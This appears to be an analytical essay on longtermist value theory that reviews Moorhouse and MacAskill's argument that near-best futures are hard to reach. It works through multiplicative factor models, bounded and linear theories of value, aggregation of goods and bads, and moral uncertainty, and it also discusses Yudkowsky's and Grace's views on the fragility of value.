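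Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the agreement is partly an artefact of how philosophers build theories. They fit them to people's intuitions about familiar lives, and theories that agree on those cases can diverge everywhere else. A civilisation able to design new kinds of mind would create lives very different from the familiar ones. It might fill its territory with "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss with no meaningful autonomy or growth. For an objective-list theorist, this would waste nearly all the possible value. If hedonists are right, a civilisation of friendship, striving and discovery could be just as wasteful, because the same resources could have supported far more bliss.

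The inhabitants would have no reason to complain in either case, because a being in bliss doesn't miss autonomy, and someone with a full and interesting life doesn't miss an intensity of pleasure that no one has ever felt.

**The allocation of space.** Settling other star systems looks feasible, and the first waves of settlement might claim essentially all the resources our descendants will ever reach. These early claims could last if settled systems are easier to defend than to attack. A first-come, first-served rule might give most of the accessible universe to the few people who were fastest and most willing to grab it. Dividing it equally among everyone alive at the time, with little scope for trade, would give many galaxies to people who had no use for them, would squander them, or would use them for harm.

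Some environmentalists, and some people who care above all about preventing suffering, might want to keep most of the cosmos as a permanent nature reserve. Anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than barren rock would see this as an almost total loss. So here too, every available rule is a catastrophe on some view.

Life on Earth could be splendid under any of these rules. Nobody would lose anything they already had, and the waste would happen in galaxies that most people never thought about.

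Moorhouse and MacAskill add many other possible errors, including banning the most valuable goods as unnatural, filling the universe with near-identical lives when variety matters, and accepting too much suffering for the sake of autonomy. They give a numerical example for the error of caring less about later years simply because they are later. Consider a policy in 2100 that makes the next year better by one unit and every year from 2300 onwards worse by half a unit, for a million years. A government that discounts the future by 2% a year would count the loss as about 0.44 units and adopt the policy. Without discounting, the loss is about 500,000 units. (In their own version the losses begin in 2250, which is slightly too early for a 2% discounter to accept the trade.)

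The essay doesn't estimate how likely any of these possibilities is, but it makes a good case that we can't rely on wealth and personal freedom to avoid them. People who get what they want for themselves won't necessarily get population ethics right.

### Why eutopia seems close

Near-best futures can seem almost within reach, even if they are very hard to achieve, because goods that we can just about attain seem larger to us than they are. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to the hedonic treadmill, the tendency to believe that life would be almost perfect if we had one more thing, and then to adjust once we have it. Looking back, people agree that life has improved, but they now see more that needs to go right.

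The same thing might happen to a whole civilisation. Once its people reached common-sense utopia, they would get used to it and notice ways to improve it further. After several rounds of this, they might conclude that our world had been much further from a near-best one than anyone thought.

I don't think the comparison with the treadmill gives much independent support to the view that eutopia is hard. The treadmill explains why people's judgements change after they get what they wanted, but it doesn't show which judgement was correct. An easygoing liberal could say the first judgement was right and the later restlessness is the illusion. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that the comparison can mislead, since it suggests that people will always notice what is missing. With the four errors above, people may not notice. Future people could even engineer their own and their children's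 preferences so that a mediocre world fully satisfies them.

### An older claim that value is fragile

The idea that one mistake could ruin a future is older than these essays. In January 2009, Yudkowsky claimed in *Value is Fragile* that any future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals reliably and in detail. He used "goal system" to mean anything that has aims and the power to pursue them. The inheritance had to include "metamorals", the standards people use to revise their morals, so he wasn't asking for the values of 2009 to last forever. He was happy to imagine strange beings with pleasures we couldn't understand.

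Yudkowsky argues by removing one value at a time. A mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of boredom might find a single excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feelings that people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real, and so feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. A third might make real discoveries but have no consciousness, so that nobody enjoyed them. In each case, he thought, losing one value destroys the worth of the rest: "A single blow and all value shatters." He added that not every such loss would do this, but that more than one could.

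The essay states this conclusion more than it defends it. Yudkowsky wrote that the full defence relied on three quarters of his earlier posts, but some readers who knew those posts still disagreed. One of them, whom Yudkowsky addressed as Robin, had read them all and asked in an early discussion, *What is human morals and metamorals?*, whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Others expected evolution or competition to preserve some of what we care about. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought an evolved alien species would very probably have something like pleasure and pain, might well want novelty, and would probably lack a sense of humour. He thought pleasure, pain and a desire for novelty were less likely in an AI that cared only about making paperclips. Another reader replied that preserving many values wouldn't help, since on Yudkowsky's view losing a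 single critical one is enough to lose most of the future's value.

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, later questioned whether small errors would really destroy all of the future's value. The usual examples involve a person who lists human values and forgets one, which Grace compared to describing a face and leaving out the nostrils. A machine that learns faces from many examples tends instead to get them slightly wrong, and the result usually still looks very much like a face. What it learns about human values might likewise be slightly wrong throughout, without anything important missing entirely.

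Grace also pointed out that the argument assumes a sudden takeover that makes the faulty values permanent. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can keep correcting them, and the outcome depends on whether correction keeps pace with the systems' growing influence. Law and social pressure already correct companies and governments, though imperfectly. Even if some faults became permanent, Grace thought we might still recognise the result as a wondrous utopia, though not the best we could have imagined.

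The newer argument bears on that last suggestion, because a wondrous utopia that falls short of the best could be worth 0.9 or 0.001 as much, and we can't tell which from how wondrous it looks. Moorhouse and MacAskill could accept everything Grace wrote about machine learning and still think that most of the possible value would be lost. Yudkowsky feared a future controlled by minds that lacked some essential human value, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill describe errors that humans could make with all their present values intact, because those values don't settle how many people there should be or who should own a galaxy.

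### A product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill propose a simple model to show how one flaw can undo many successes. A civilisation gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of several factors, such as its treatment of digital beings or its use of space, and the value of its future is the product of those scores. If the scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021, almost entirely because of the 0.03.

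To turn the model into a forecast, suppose there are five independent factors, and every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely on each. Each factor averages 0.5, so the average value of the future is 0.5⁵, or 0.031. Three in four futures are worth less than 0.034. The 99.9th percentile, which the essay uses here for a best feasible future, is 0.48.

A future is mostly great if it reaches half of that top value, or 0.24. The essay doesn't give the share of futures that do, but its assumptions imply about 1.5%. Elsewhere it defines a best feasible future by the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64 in this model. By that stricter standard, only about 0.6% of futures are mostly great.

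The next table compares this with two variations. In one, the five factors move together perfectly, so a civilisation gets the same score on all of them. In the other, the factors are independent, but the value of the future is their average instead of their product. The first three numbers for independent factors come from the essay, and MacAskill gives the mean for factors that move together in *How to Make the Future Better*, a later essay in the series. The rest are calculated from the same uniform scores.

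| | Product, independent factors | Product, factors move together | Average, independent factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean value | 0.031 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.995 | 0.87 |
| Share reaching half of the 99.9th percentile | 1.5% | 13% | 69% |

In both versions of the product, the curve is highest at zero and declines all the way to the maximum value, without the second peak that the all-or-nothing view predicts. With independent factors, about 68% of futures achieve less than a twentieth of the maximum value, and about 30% achieve between a twentieth and a half. Adding some probability of extinction would only make the peak at zero taller. So if the model is roughly right, survival isn't enough for a good future, and a fair share of the futures in which we survive fall in the middle range, where the all-or-nothing view puts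 almost none.

### Testing the model

The factors are probably not entirely independent. A society that reasons well about digital minds would probably reason well about wellbeing too, and one that ignores evidence in one area may ignore it in others. Such a common cause moves the results towards the middle column, where the mean is more than five times higher even though no single factor has improved.

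MacAskill infers from this that a single decision-maker who might get everything right could be better in expectation than many who would almost certainly get some things right and others wrong, even if the single one did slightly worse on each issue. He finds the argument intriguing but urges caution because centralised power has a terrible record.

Success on one factor could also make success on another less likely. With fixed resources, a larger population may mean a lower average quality of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that a society obsessed with avoiding moral error could become so meddling and cautious that it lost its freedom and openness. Such tradeoffs would make the chance of doing well on every factor even lower than in the independent model.

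The pessimism depends heavily on multiplying the factors. If value is instead their average, more than two thirds of futures are mostly great, even though civilisations make exactly the same mistakes (right-hand column).

The best argument for multiplying is that some goods are worth little without others. On the total view, a civilisation's value is the number of lives times their average wellbeing, so an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living has little of the value it could have. People who care less about size may still think that the value of happiness, autonomy and diversity depends on having all three. A future of happy, free clones would then fall far short of the ideal, as would a varied population of happy beings engineered as drones.

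Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer two comparisons with present-day life. Personal wealth is distributed roughly as if several factors were multiplied together, and people who are lucky in every factor end up hundreds of times richer than those who are lucky in most. But how people acquire wealth is poor evidence about what makes a world good. Their comparison with individual wellbeing is more relevant. Severe depression can reduce the wellbeing of someone with money, friends and satisfying work to near that of the median person. But the median is well above zero, so this example shows a large loss but not a near-total one.

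Whether errors multiply also depends on how far each one spreads. A mistaken theory of wellbeing that governs a whole civilisation reduces the value of everything in it. If a thousand independent societies each adopt their own theory, each mistake reduces only the value of the society that makes it, and the total is the sum across societies. The model therefore fits a uniform civilisation better than a divided one.

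Moorhouse and MacAskill present uniform scores as a toy assumption, and it could be wrong in either direction. If prosperity guaranteed a score of at least 0.8 on every factor, with all scores above that equally likely, the average value of the future would be about 0.59 and the model would give little reason for pessimism. But for some of the errors in the essay, the uniform assumption makes very low scores far too unlikely. It gives only a 1% chance of a score below 0.01, while a civilisation that never leaves the solar system may achieve less than a billionth of the possible scale. How bad that is depends on whether value keeps growing in proportion to resources, as in linear theories, or approaches a ceiling, as in bounded ones.

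Every score in the model lies above zero, so every future in it is at least slightly good. Yet several of the essay's own examples, such as vast numbers of suffering digital minds, could make a future worse than extinction. Extending the scores to −1 wouldn't fix this, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one. A civilisation that scored −0.5 on its treatment of digital beings and −0.5 on punishment would get +0.25 for the two combined.

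Allowing for harm also means that a high score on scale isn't always a success, because a larger population makes the future worse if the average life is bad. MacAskill says that the series concentrates on making good futures better and doesn't dismiss the danger of astronomical suffering. That focus is reasonable, but it means that the model's mean of 0.031 covers only futures that are good to some degree. A forecast that included harmful futures could have a lower mean.

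Carl Shulman, commenting on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, objected that if value is the product of a great many fragile factors, the others will go wrong whichever ones you fix, and the future will still be an extreme failure. Multiplying its value by ten might only raise it from a ten-billionth of the optimum to a billionth. He thought far more was at stake in worlds where better reasoning, bargaining and wealth systematically make things go right. In those worlds, preventing a disaster such as a whimsical permanent dictatorship could preserve nearly all the value of a near-best future.

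MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors. He agreed that the point holds with a hundred factors but thought it might not with five. He suggested working on situations where society has already got all but one factor right, or on things that improve every factor together.

A fragile world has the most room for improvement, but each separate improvement adds the most value in a world where nearly everything else goes well. In the five-factor model, making one factor perfect doubles the average value of the future, which adds only 0.031. If the other four factors are already perfect, perfecting the last adds 0.5, sixteen times as much.

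If there were many factors, the scale's definition of a best feasible future would also leave out nearly all of the expected value. A score of 1 is set at the point that only the best 0.01% of futures exceed, and another reader, in the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, wondered whether much of the value might lie beyond it. With five independent factors, only about 0.2% of the expected value lies there, but with a hundred, more than 99% does.

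## Which theories of value make a near-best future easy to reach?

Theories of value disagree about how value grows with resources, and so about whether a small, happy civilisation has wasted its chances. Moorhouse and MacAskill sort the theories by how likely a mostly great future would be, by each theory's own standard, if humanity survived and nobody tried harder than people do today to bring about the best possible outcome. A theory is fussy if such futures would be very unlikely, say below 1%, and the more likely they would be, the more easygoing the theory is. They conclude that nearly every plausible theory is fussy.

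### Linear views

On a linear view, doing the same good thing with twice the resources is worth twice as much, and what happens in one region of space doesn't affect how much value another region contributes. Total utilitarianism is the standard example.

A civilisation starting from Earth could reach about 20 billion galaxies. If our descendants perfected the Milky Way and nobody did anything good with the rest, the future would be worth one 20-billionth as much as the best feasible future. A mostly-great future requires using at least ten billion galaxies well.

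That alone doesn't make linear views fussy, because people might fill billions of galaxies anyway, out of ambition or habit. But to reach a near-best future, they would also have to use those galaxies well. On a linear view, some arrangement of matter and energy produces more value per unit of resources than any other, and the best outcome contains as many copies of it as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill think very few likely arrangements are even half as efficient. If so, most of the reachable universe has to be used for almost exactly the right thing, and linear views are very fussy. If ordinary good lives were more than half as efficient as the best arrangement, expansion would be nearly enough for a near-best future.

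Total utilitarians might instead use the galaxies' resources to look for a way to create infinite value, or to bargain with distant civilisations or with whoever runs our universe if it is a simulation. Extra resources would help less and less with these projects, because people would try the most promising approaches first. But a civilisation devoted to one of them would still be very unusual, so a near-best future would remain hard to reach.

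Value could also grow faster or more slowly than resources. If it grows faster, only the very largest civilisations come close to the best, which makes the theory even fussier. If it grows more slowly but without limit, the result depends heavily on the exact curve. A perfect Milky Way scores about 0.000007 if value grows with the square root of resources. It scores 0.53, which is mostly great, if value grows as log(1 + n), where n is the number of star systems in good use, out of about 10²² within reach.

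Moorhouse and MacAskill set these slower-growing views aside because they have most of the problems of both linear views and views with a ceiling. That may be a good reason to reject the logarithmic view, but it doesn't show that the view is fussy about size. Common-sense utopia, which takes up one star system, still scores only 0.014 on the logarithmic view.

### Why value might have a ceiling

People who find the fussy verdict absurd usually want to say that value has an upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a simple version, bounded total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing and applies a function that always rises but never passes a ceiling. One example is v(x) = 1 − e^(−x), where x is the amount of good. One unit of good is worth 0.63, five units are worth 0.993, and no amount is worth more than 1.

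One attraction of a ceiling on value is that it rules out some alarming gambles. One such gamble gives up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 1 in 100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. On a linear view, common-sense utopia is worth at most 10⁻²² as much as a near-best future, because it uses only about one star system in 10²². The gamble is worth about 10⁻⁵ as much as a near-best future, so it comes out roughly 10¹⁷ times better than the guaranteed utopia.

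The St Petersburg game raises a similar problem. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units if the first toss lands heads, and it doubles with every extra toss. Each possible length of game adds one unit to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite, so someone who values prizes linearly should pay any finite price to play. Someone who values them by v(x) should pay no more than about 2.6 units.

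Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that a ceiling on value has its own drawback. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of winning by 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

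Beckstead and Thomas call people who accept every swap reckless and people who stop timid. At some point, a timid person refuses a slightly smaller chance of a prize, however much bigger the prize gets. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. For people who rank prospects by expected value, being timid means putting an upper limit on value. Suppose the dying person values x more years at 1 − e^(−x/1000). They take four swaps, which brings them to 10,000 years, but would refuse the fifth even if it offered a trillion trillion years.

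That refusal looks odd, but recklessness has serious problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that it conflicts with very plausible principles about when one prospect is better than another, and that reckless people must prefer even the tiniest chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite one. So the strange consequences of ceilings aren't enough to refute them, because every view of these gambles has strange consequences.

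A ceiling on value makes eutopia easy to reach only if it is neither too low nor too high. If the next two centuries of ordinary life would take us to 0.993 of the maximum, the millions of years after that could add at most 0.007, and there would be little reason to worry about extinction in two centuries' time. If the ceiling is instead so high that all the resources within reach amount to only 0.01 units, half of them would produce 50.1% of the value that all of them would, so value is in practice linear in resources.

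Intuitions about gambles don't settle how valuable common-sense utopia is relative to the best future. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports its authors' feeling that no future would be worth a 99.9% risk of painless extinction if the alternative were a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Refusing that gamble, like refusing the one with a 10% chance of the best future, sets only a low minimum for the value of common-sense utopia, in this case 0.001.

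### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

The most natural ceiling applies to everything of value that ever exists, including past animals and any alien civilisations. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a view would be linear in practice. Humanity probably contributes only a very small part of the universe's total value, and any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch.

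Suppose humanity can add up to 10 units of good. Let the value of the universe be x/(1 + x), where x is the total units of good it contains, so that value has a ceiling of 1. If we are alone, adding 5 units achieves 92% of what adding 10 would. If the rest of the universe already contains 1,000 units, adding 5 achieves only 50%, so events we'll never hear about can turn an easygoing view into a fussy one.

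Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove theorems of this kind for a range of theories, including average utilitarianism, on which the best world is the one with the highest average wellbeing. For example, say there are ten billion people with a wellbeing of 1 each, and we can either raise them all to 2 or leave them as they are and add a trillion people at 1.5. An average utilitarian would raise the existing people, since the averages are 2 and about 1.5. But if there are also 10¹³ other individuals with an average wellbeing of zero, whom our choice doesn't affect, the averages become 0.002 and 0.137, and the average utilitarian prefers to add the trillion people.

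The unaffected population is probably at least that large. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have died since the dinosaurs died out. Even when weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, these mammals are equivalent to about 10¹³ present-day humans. The universe is also at least 100 times bigger than the part we could ever reach, so if life is common, nearly all of it is beyond our influence.

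This changes how much an average utilitarian should care about survival. Tarsney and Thomas consider ten billion people, each with a wellbeing of 1, who face a 50% risk of losing a future population of 10¹⁷, each with a wellbeing of 2. With no background population, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth giving up 2% of present wellbeing. With 10²⁰ background individuals at an average wellbeing of zero, cutting the risk by one in 100 million is worth giving up 20%, which matches the linear view's answer to three significant figures.

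However, the theorems don't cover every theory with a ceiling. The informal argument about short pieces of curve also works only if our contribution is small compared with the distance over which the curve bends, not just compared with the universe. With v(x) = 1 − e^(−x), adding 5 units achieves 99% of what adding 10 would, with or without the 1,000 units elsewhere. The hyperbolic tangent, the example of a bounded function in *Beyond Existential Risk*, behaves the same way at large totals.

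I doubt this successfully defends the easygoing view. With 1,000 units already in existence, v(x) is so close to its maximum that everything humanity could do would add less than 10⁻⁴³⁴. A near-best future would be easy to reach, but anyone who cared even slightly about something else would have no practical reason to pursue it.

Could we just ignore what we can't affect? Someone might apply average utilitarianism only to people in our causal future. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the idea of making the world better and replaces it with making one's own part of it better. It also sets people with identical values against each other. In their example, Ann first chooses whether to create one person with a wellbeing of 0 who will die before Ben makes his choice, or one with a wellbeing of −1 who will live after it. Ben then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If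 Ann makes the harmless choice, Ben will create the one person at 6, since he no longer counts the person who has died. Ann foresees this and creates the miserable person, because the three people at 5 then give Ben the higher average. Both of them would have preferred the harmless choice followed by three people at 5. (The names are added here.)

### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

Another way to keep the rest of the universe out of the calculation is to apply the ceiling to the difference humanity makes, so that the number of aliens doesn't matter. But a person with this view will sometimes prefer a prospect that is plainly worse for the world.

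Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) give an example with a fair coin in *On the desire to make a difference*. The numbers measure how good the world turns out to be, and s is positive.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + s |

Options A and B each have a 50% chance of leading to a value of 10. Otherwise, A leads to 20 and B leads to something better. B therefore stochastically dominates A, meaning B is at least as likely to reach any given level of goodness and more likely to reach some levels. Someone who only wants the world to be good should choose B.

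But A makes a difference of 10 however the coin lands, while B makes a difference of 0 or 20 + s. A person who dislikes risk in the difference they make will choose A if s is small. If there is also a ceiling on how much a difference can be worth, they may choose A no matter how large s is. For example, if a difference of d is worth 1 − e^(−d/10), A is worth 0.63 and B is worth less than 0.5 on average.

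Greaves and colleagues also show that two people with such preferences can defeat their own purpose. Each can either save two lives for certain, with a small harmful side effect, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one succeeds. If both people gamble, they save four lives between them and do no harm. If both are sufficiently averse to risk in their own contribution, they choose the safe option, which also saves four lives in total but causes the harmful side effect twice.

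*Better difference-making views* suggests repairs. One is to sort each option's possible outcomes from worst to best before comparing the options. Sorted this way, the outcomes are 0 and 10 for doing nothing, 10 and 20 for A, and 10 and 20 + s for B. A improves on doing nothing by 10 and 10, and B by 10 and 10 + s, so B correctly ranks above A. Under most of the repairs, according to the post, the choice between two options can still depend on whether a third is available.

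Sorting has a bigger drawback for someone hoping for an easy eutopia. With enough uncertainty about the rest of the universe, it removes most of the effect of the ceiling along with the conflict with stochastic dominance. Suppose the value of the rest of the universe could be anything from 0 to 1,000, and we have no idea where in that range it falls. Adding 10 units for certain and adding 20 units with a probability of one half both raise nearly every place in the sorted list by 10. On the repaired view, the two options are therefore almost equally good, just as they would be on a linear view.

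### Weighing goods against bads

Suppose we accept a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes anyway. Most large futures will contain some bads, such as lives full of suffering, and we can include them in two ways. *Separate aggregation* applies the curve to the goods and the bads separately, then subtracts the second result from the first. *Joint aggregation* subtracts the bads from the goods first, then applies the curve to the net amount. The next table uses v(x) for goods and its mirror image for bads.

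| Goods | Bads | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000,005 | 1,000,000 | 0.00 | 0.993 |

With separate aggregation, five goods and no bads are much better than ten goods and one bad. The extra goods add almost nothing because the value from goods is already near its upper limit, while the first bad does the most damage. With joint aggregation, ten goods and one bad are better.

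Moorhouse and MacAskill think separate aggregation is the more natural method, and show that it makes a view extremely fussy. Say common-sense utopia, in one star system, is worth 0.5 or more. Now imagine a civilisation that has spread to all 10²² stars and uses every one of them wonderfully, except for a single star system's worth of resources that goes to bads. The goods are worth almost exactly 1. The bads are worth −0.5 or less, by symmetry. So the future isn't mostly great, or at best is on the borderline, because of one part in 10²². Out of the world's wealth of about $400 trillion, that share would be four millionths of a cent. (Moorhouse and MacAskill give less than a ten-millionth of a cent, which looks like a confusion of cents and dollars.)

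The more valuable common-sense utopia is, the more one bad star system lowers the value of an enormous civilisation. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, that civilisation is worth 0.2. If bads matter more than goods, an even smaller amount of bad would cause the same loss.

A higher ceiling would allow a near-best future to contain more bads. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply in a footnote that raising the ceiling makes the view approximately linear, and so fussy again. But a ceiling can be high enough to allow many more bads without making the view approximately linear. Suppose it takes 10²⁰ star systems of common-sense utopia to get halfway to the ceiling. A civilisation that uses a tenth of the reachable stars for good and a thousandth for horrors would then score about 0.93 out of 1. That future counts as near-best even though most of the reachable stars are unused and 10¹⁹ star systems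 are full of misery.

Separate aggregation can therefore be easygoing if the ceiling is put there, but it is hard to see why anyone would do so. A single common-sense utopia would be worth about 7 × 10⁻²¹, so putting the ceiling there means giving up the intuition that made a ceiling attractive. The required height also depends on how many stars are within reach, which has nothing to do with ethics. Moorhouse and MacAskill also object that the view is poorly motivated, which is the stronger part of their reply.

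Joint aggregation avoids the problem of the single bad star, but it has its own problem, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale-tipping (bottom row of the table). A future with a million galaxies of misery and enough galaxies of happiness to balance them exactly has the same value as extinction. If common-sense utopia is near-best on its own, adding one around a single star makes the whole future near-best. It seems wrong that such a tiny change could matter so much.

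Part of what is disturbing here doesn't depend on a ceiling, because a linear theorist also thinks that enough happiness elsewhere can cancel out a million galaxies of misery, and that adding a utopia to the result is exactly as good as creating one from nothing. The ceiling adds the implication that hardly anything better is possible. Someone who already accepts the cancelling may find that tolerable, but people drawn to a ceiling by common-sense intuitions are unlikely to accept the cancelling.

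### Is there a floor under badness?

The mirror-image curve assumes that a future can only get so bad. Few people who have thought about ceilings on value believe this. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a floor on how bad a future can be, since extra years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad as they add up.

A floor on value has appalling implications. If a world has 20 units of bads and no goods, its value under v(x) is within a few billionths of the floor. Separate aggregation then implies that adding a million more units of bads in exchange for a thousandth of a unit of good would be an improvement. Joint aggregation doesn't imply that, but it does imply that we should accept a coin toss between a million more units of bads and enough goods to cancel the existing 20.

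*Beyond Existential Risk* tests the idea with a solar system full of beings who live very long lives in excruciating pain. Someone could use a new technology that will either end it painlessly before it starts or make it ten times larger. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, they should use the technology only when the chance of the larger outcome is below 10%. If there is a floor on how bad things can be, and the original solar system is already nine tenths of the way to it, they should accept a chance of nearly 90%.

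Removing the floor solves this but creates another problem. Suppose common-sense utopia is close to the ceiling, and badness grows in proportion to its scale. The worst feasible future, with all 10²² reachable star systems used to produce misery, is then more than 10²² times as bad as the best feasible future is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of that future makes the expected value of human survival negative, and one of the best things anyone could do might be to help humanity die out. Putting the chance lower than that would take extraordinary confidence.

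This conclusion follows with either kind of aggregation, as long as value has a low upper limit and no lower limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that it could fail if we died out, because aliens might then settle our part of the universe and might be even more likely to create something terrible. Some people who give great weight to suffering may accept the conclusion. But such a view can't be used to argue that survival is the top priority, which an easy eutopia was supposed to help establish.

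### When you are unsure which theory is right

Few people are certain which theory of value is right, and one response is to average across the theories you find plausible. This requires a common scale, which is hard to find. Multiplying all of a theory's values by a thousand doesn't change how it ranks outcomes, but it makes that theory count for a thousand times as much in the average.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three theories, each given a credence of one third. They give these values:

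| | No ceiling or floor | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

They then compare two options. The *safety-focused* option gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The *upside-focused* option gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

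One family of methods works by picking two outcomes and assuming that the difference in value between them is the same on every theory. The two outcomes could be extinction and the best feasible future, the worst feasible future and extinction, or the worst and best feasible futures.

Another method compares the theories in pairs. The theory with no ceiling or floor and the theory with only a ceiling treat suffering the same way, so it is natural to say that the worst future is equally bad on both. Likewise, the two theories with a ceiling treat happiness the same way, so the best future is equally good on both. If both judgements hold, the best feasible future is 10,000 times as valuable on the theory without a ceiling as on the other two.

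In these results for the essay's figures, eutopia means the best feasible future and dystopia the worst. Each row is rescaled so that extinction is 0 and eutopia is 1.

| What the theories agree on | Common-sense utopia | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst to extinction | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Worst to best | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
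| Pairwise judgements | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With the top method, the badness of the upside-focused option is hundreds of times the difference in value between eutopia and extinction, because a 10% chance of dystopia is a loss of 1,000 on the theory without a floor. With the pairwise method, the upside-focused option is ten times better than the safe one. The choice of method also changes the value of common-sense utopia, which is mostly great with the top method and nearly worthless with the bottom one, even though views about the three theories stay the same.

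A statistical method, *variance normalisation*, rescales the theories so that their values are equally spread out over some prior distribution of outcomes. This is meant to give each theory equal influence. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's assumptions, the safety-focused option scores slightly higher, but the result depends on the prior. If the prior makes all four outcomes in the table of theories equally likely, the upside-focused option scores higher, by 0.51 to 0.39.

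Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the methods that fix a gap between extreme outcomes, because those methods depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Someone who fixed the gap between extinction and the best feasible future would then have had to give linear views less than a billionth of their previous weight in everyday choices. It would be very strange for linear views to stop mattering because there turned out to be more room to do good.

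*Beyond Existential Risk* adds the option of treating the gap in value between two ordinary outcomes, such as the actual world and the same world with one more stubbed toe, as the same size on every theory. It finds that none of the methods it considers makes the best outcomes better on a theory with a reasonable ceiling on value than on one without. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that, on the most plausible methods, theories without a ceiling have more at stake and should usually dominate choices between good futures, so someone unsure which theory is right should usually treat a near-best future as hard to reach.

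There is a reply in one of the paper's footnotes. If supporters of the different theories could have bargained before anyone knew what the universe was like, those who believe in unlimited value would have traded away their influence in universes like ours for more influence in universes where vastly more value is possible. The argument is ingenious, but it relies on an imaginary agreement, and it isn't obvious why anyone should be bound by it.

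Beckstead and Thomas identify a related problem for anyone who hopes that a ceiling on value will protect them from wild gambles. If you handle uncertainty about value by maximising expected utility across theories, any credence in a reckless theory makes you reckless too. Even if you are 99% sure that value has a ceiling, a large enough prize will make the remaining 1% decisive.

### The best case for an easygoing view

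Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the easygoing theories as a small fraction of the possible ones. That is a weak reason to think them unlikely, since one theory can deserve more credence than a hundred rivals if it fits our considered judgements better. Almost everyone would choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 1 in 100,000 chance of something grander, and linear theorists have to call that choice a huge mistake about value. A defender of the easygoing view can say that this judgement is more trustworthy than any abstract principle about distant aliens or balanced galaxies, and that every way of ranking tiny chances of huge prizes gives the wrong answer in some cases.

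The most defensible easygoing theory would put a low ceiling on the value of the difference humanity makes and aggregate goods and bads jointly. Someone who accepts it has to care about humanity's contribution even when doing so makes the world worse in prospect, as it sometimes will, and agree that adding one utopia to a million galaxies of balanced misery and joy can produce a near-best future. They also have to choose between a floor on value, which makes it acceptable to multiply an existing hell for a modest chance of ending it, and no floor, which probably makes extinction desirable.

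With the floor in place, this theory supports much of the all-or-nothing view. Nearly every large future with clearly more good than bad would have a value close to 1, and extinction would have a value of 0. But a large future with clearly more bad than good would be close to −1, so survival would be worth securing only if our descendants were more likely to do good overall than harm.

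## Are the best uses of resources so good that all others hardly count?

A low ceiling on value would bunch futures near the top, because almost any good civilisation would come close to the best. The future could also split in two if hardly anything comes close to the best. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this *extremity of the best*, meaning that the most efficient use of resources yields far more value per unit than almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call that use "valorium", whatever it turns out to be. If hedonism is true, valorium might be the kind of computer that produces the most pleasure per joule.

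On this view, a civilisation that fills its galaxies with valorium has an enormously good future. One that fills them with anything else gets orders of magnitude less value from them, however happy its people are. So a graph of the probability of each level of value would have one hump near 0 and another near 1.

### Most survivors would be in the low group

People who treat the future as all or nothing usually expect it to be close to the best possible if civilization survives. But if the best uses of resources are so much better than all others, most futures in which civilization survives are probably worth little compared with the best.

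In the invented forecast with two sharp peaks, four in five of the futures that avoided extinction ended up with a value near zero. Moving another tenth of those futures to the upper peak added about four times as much value as removing the risk of extinction.

A broad definition of existential catastrophe would rescue maxipok here, but only by counting every permanent failure to make valorium as a catastrophe.

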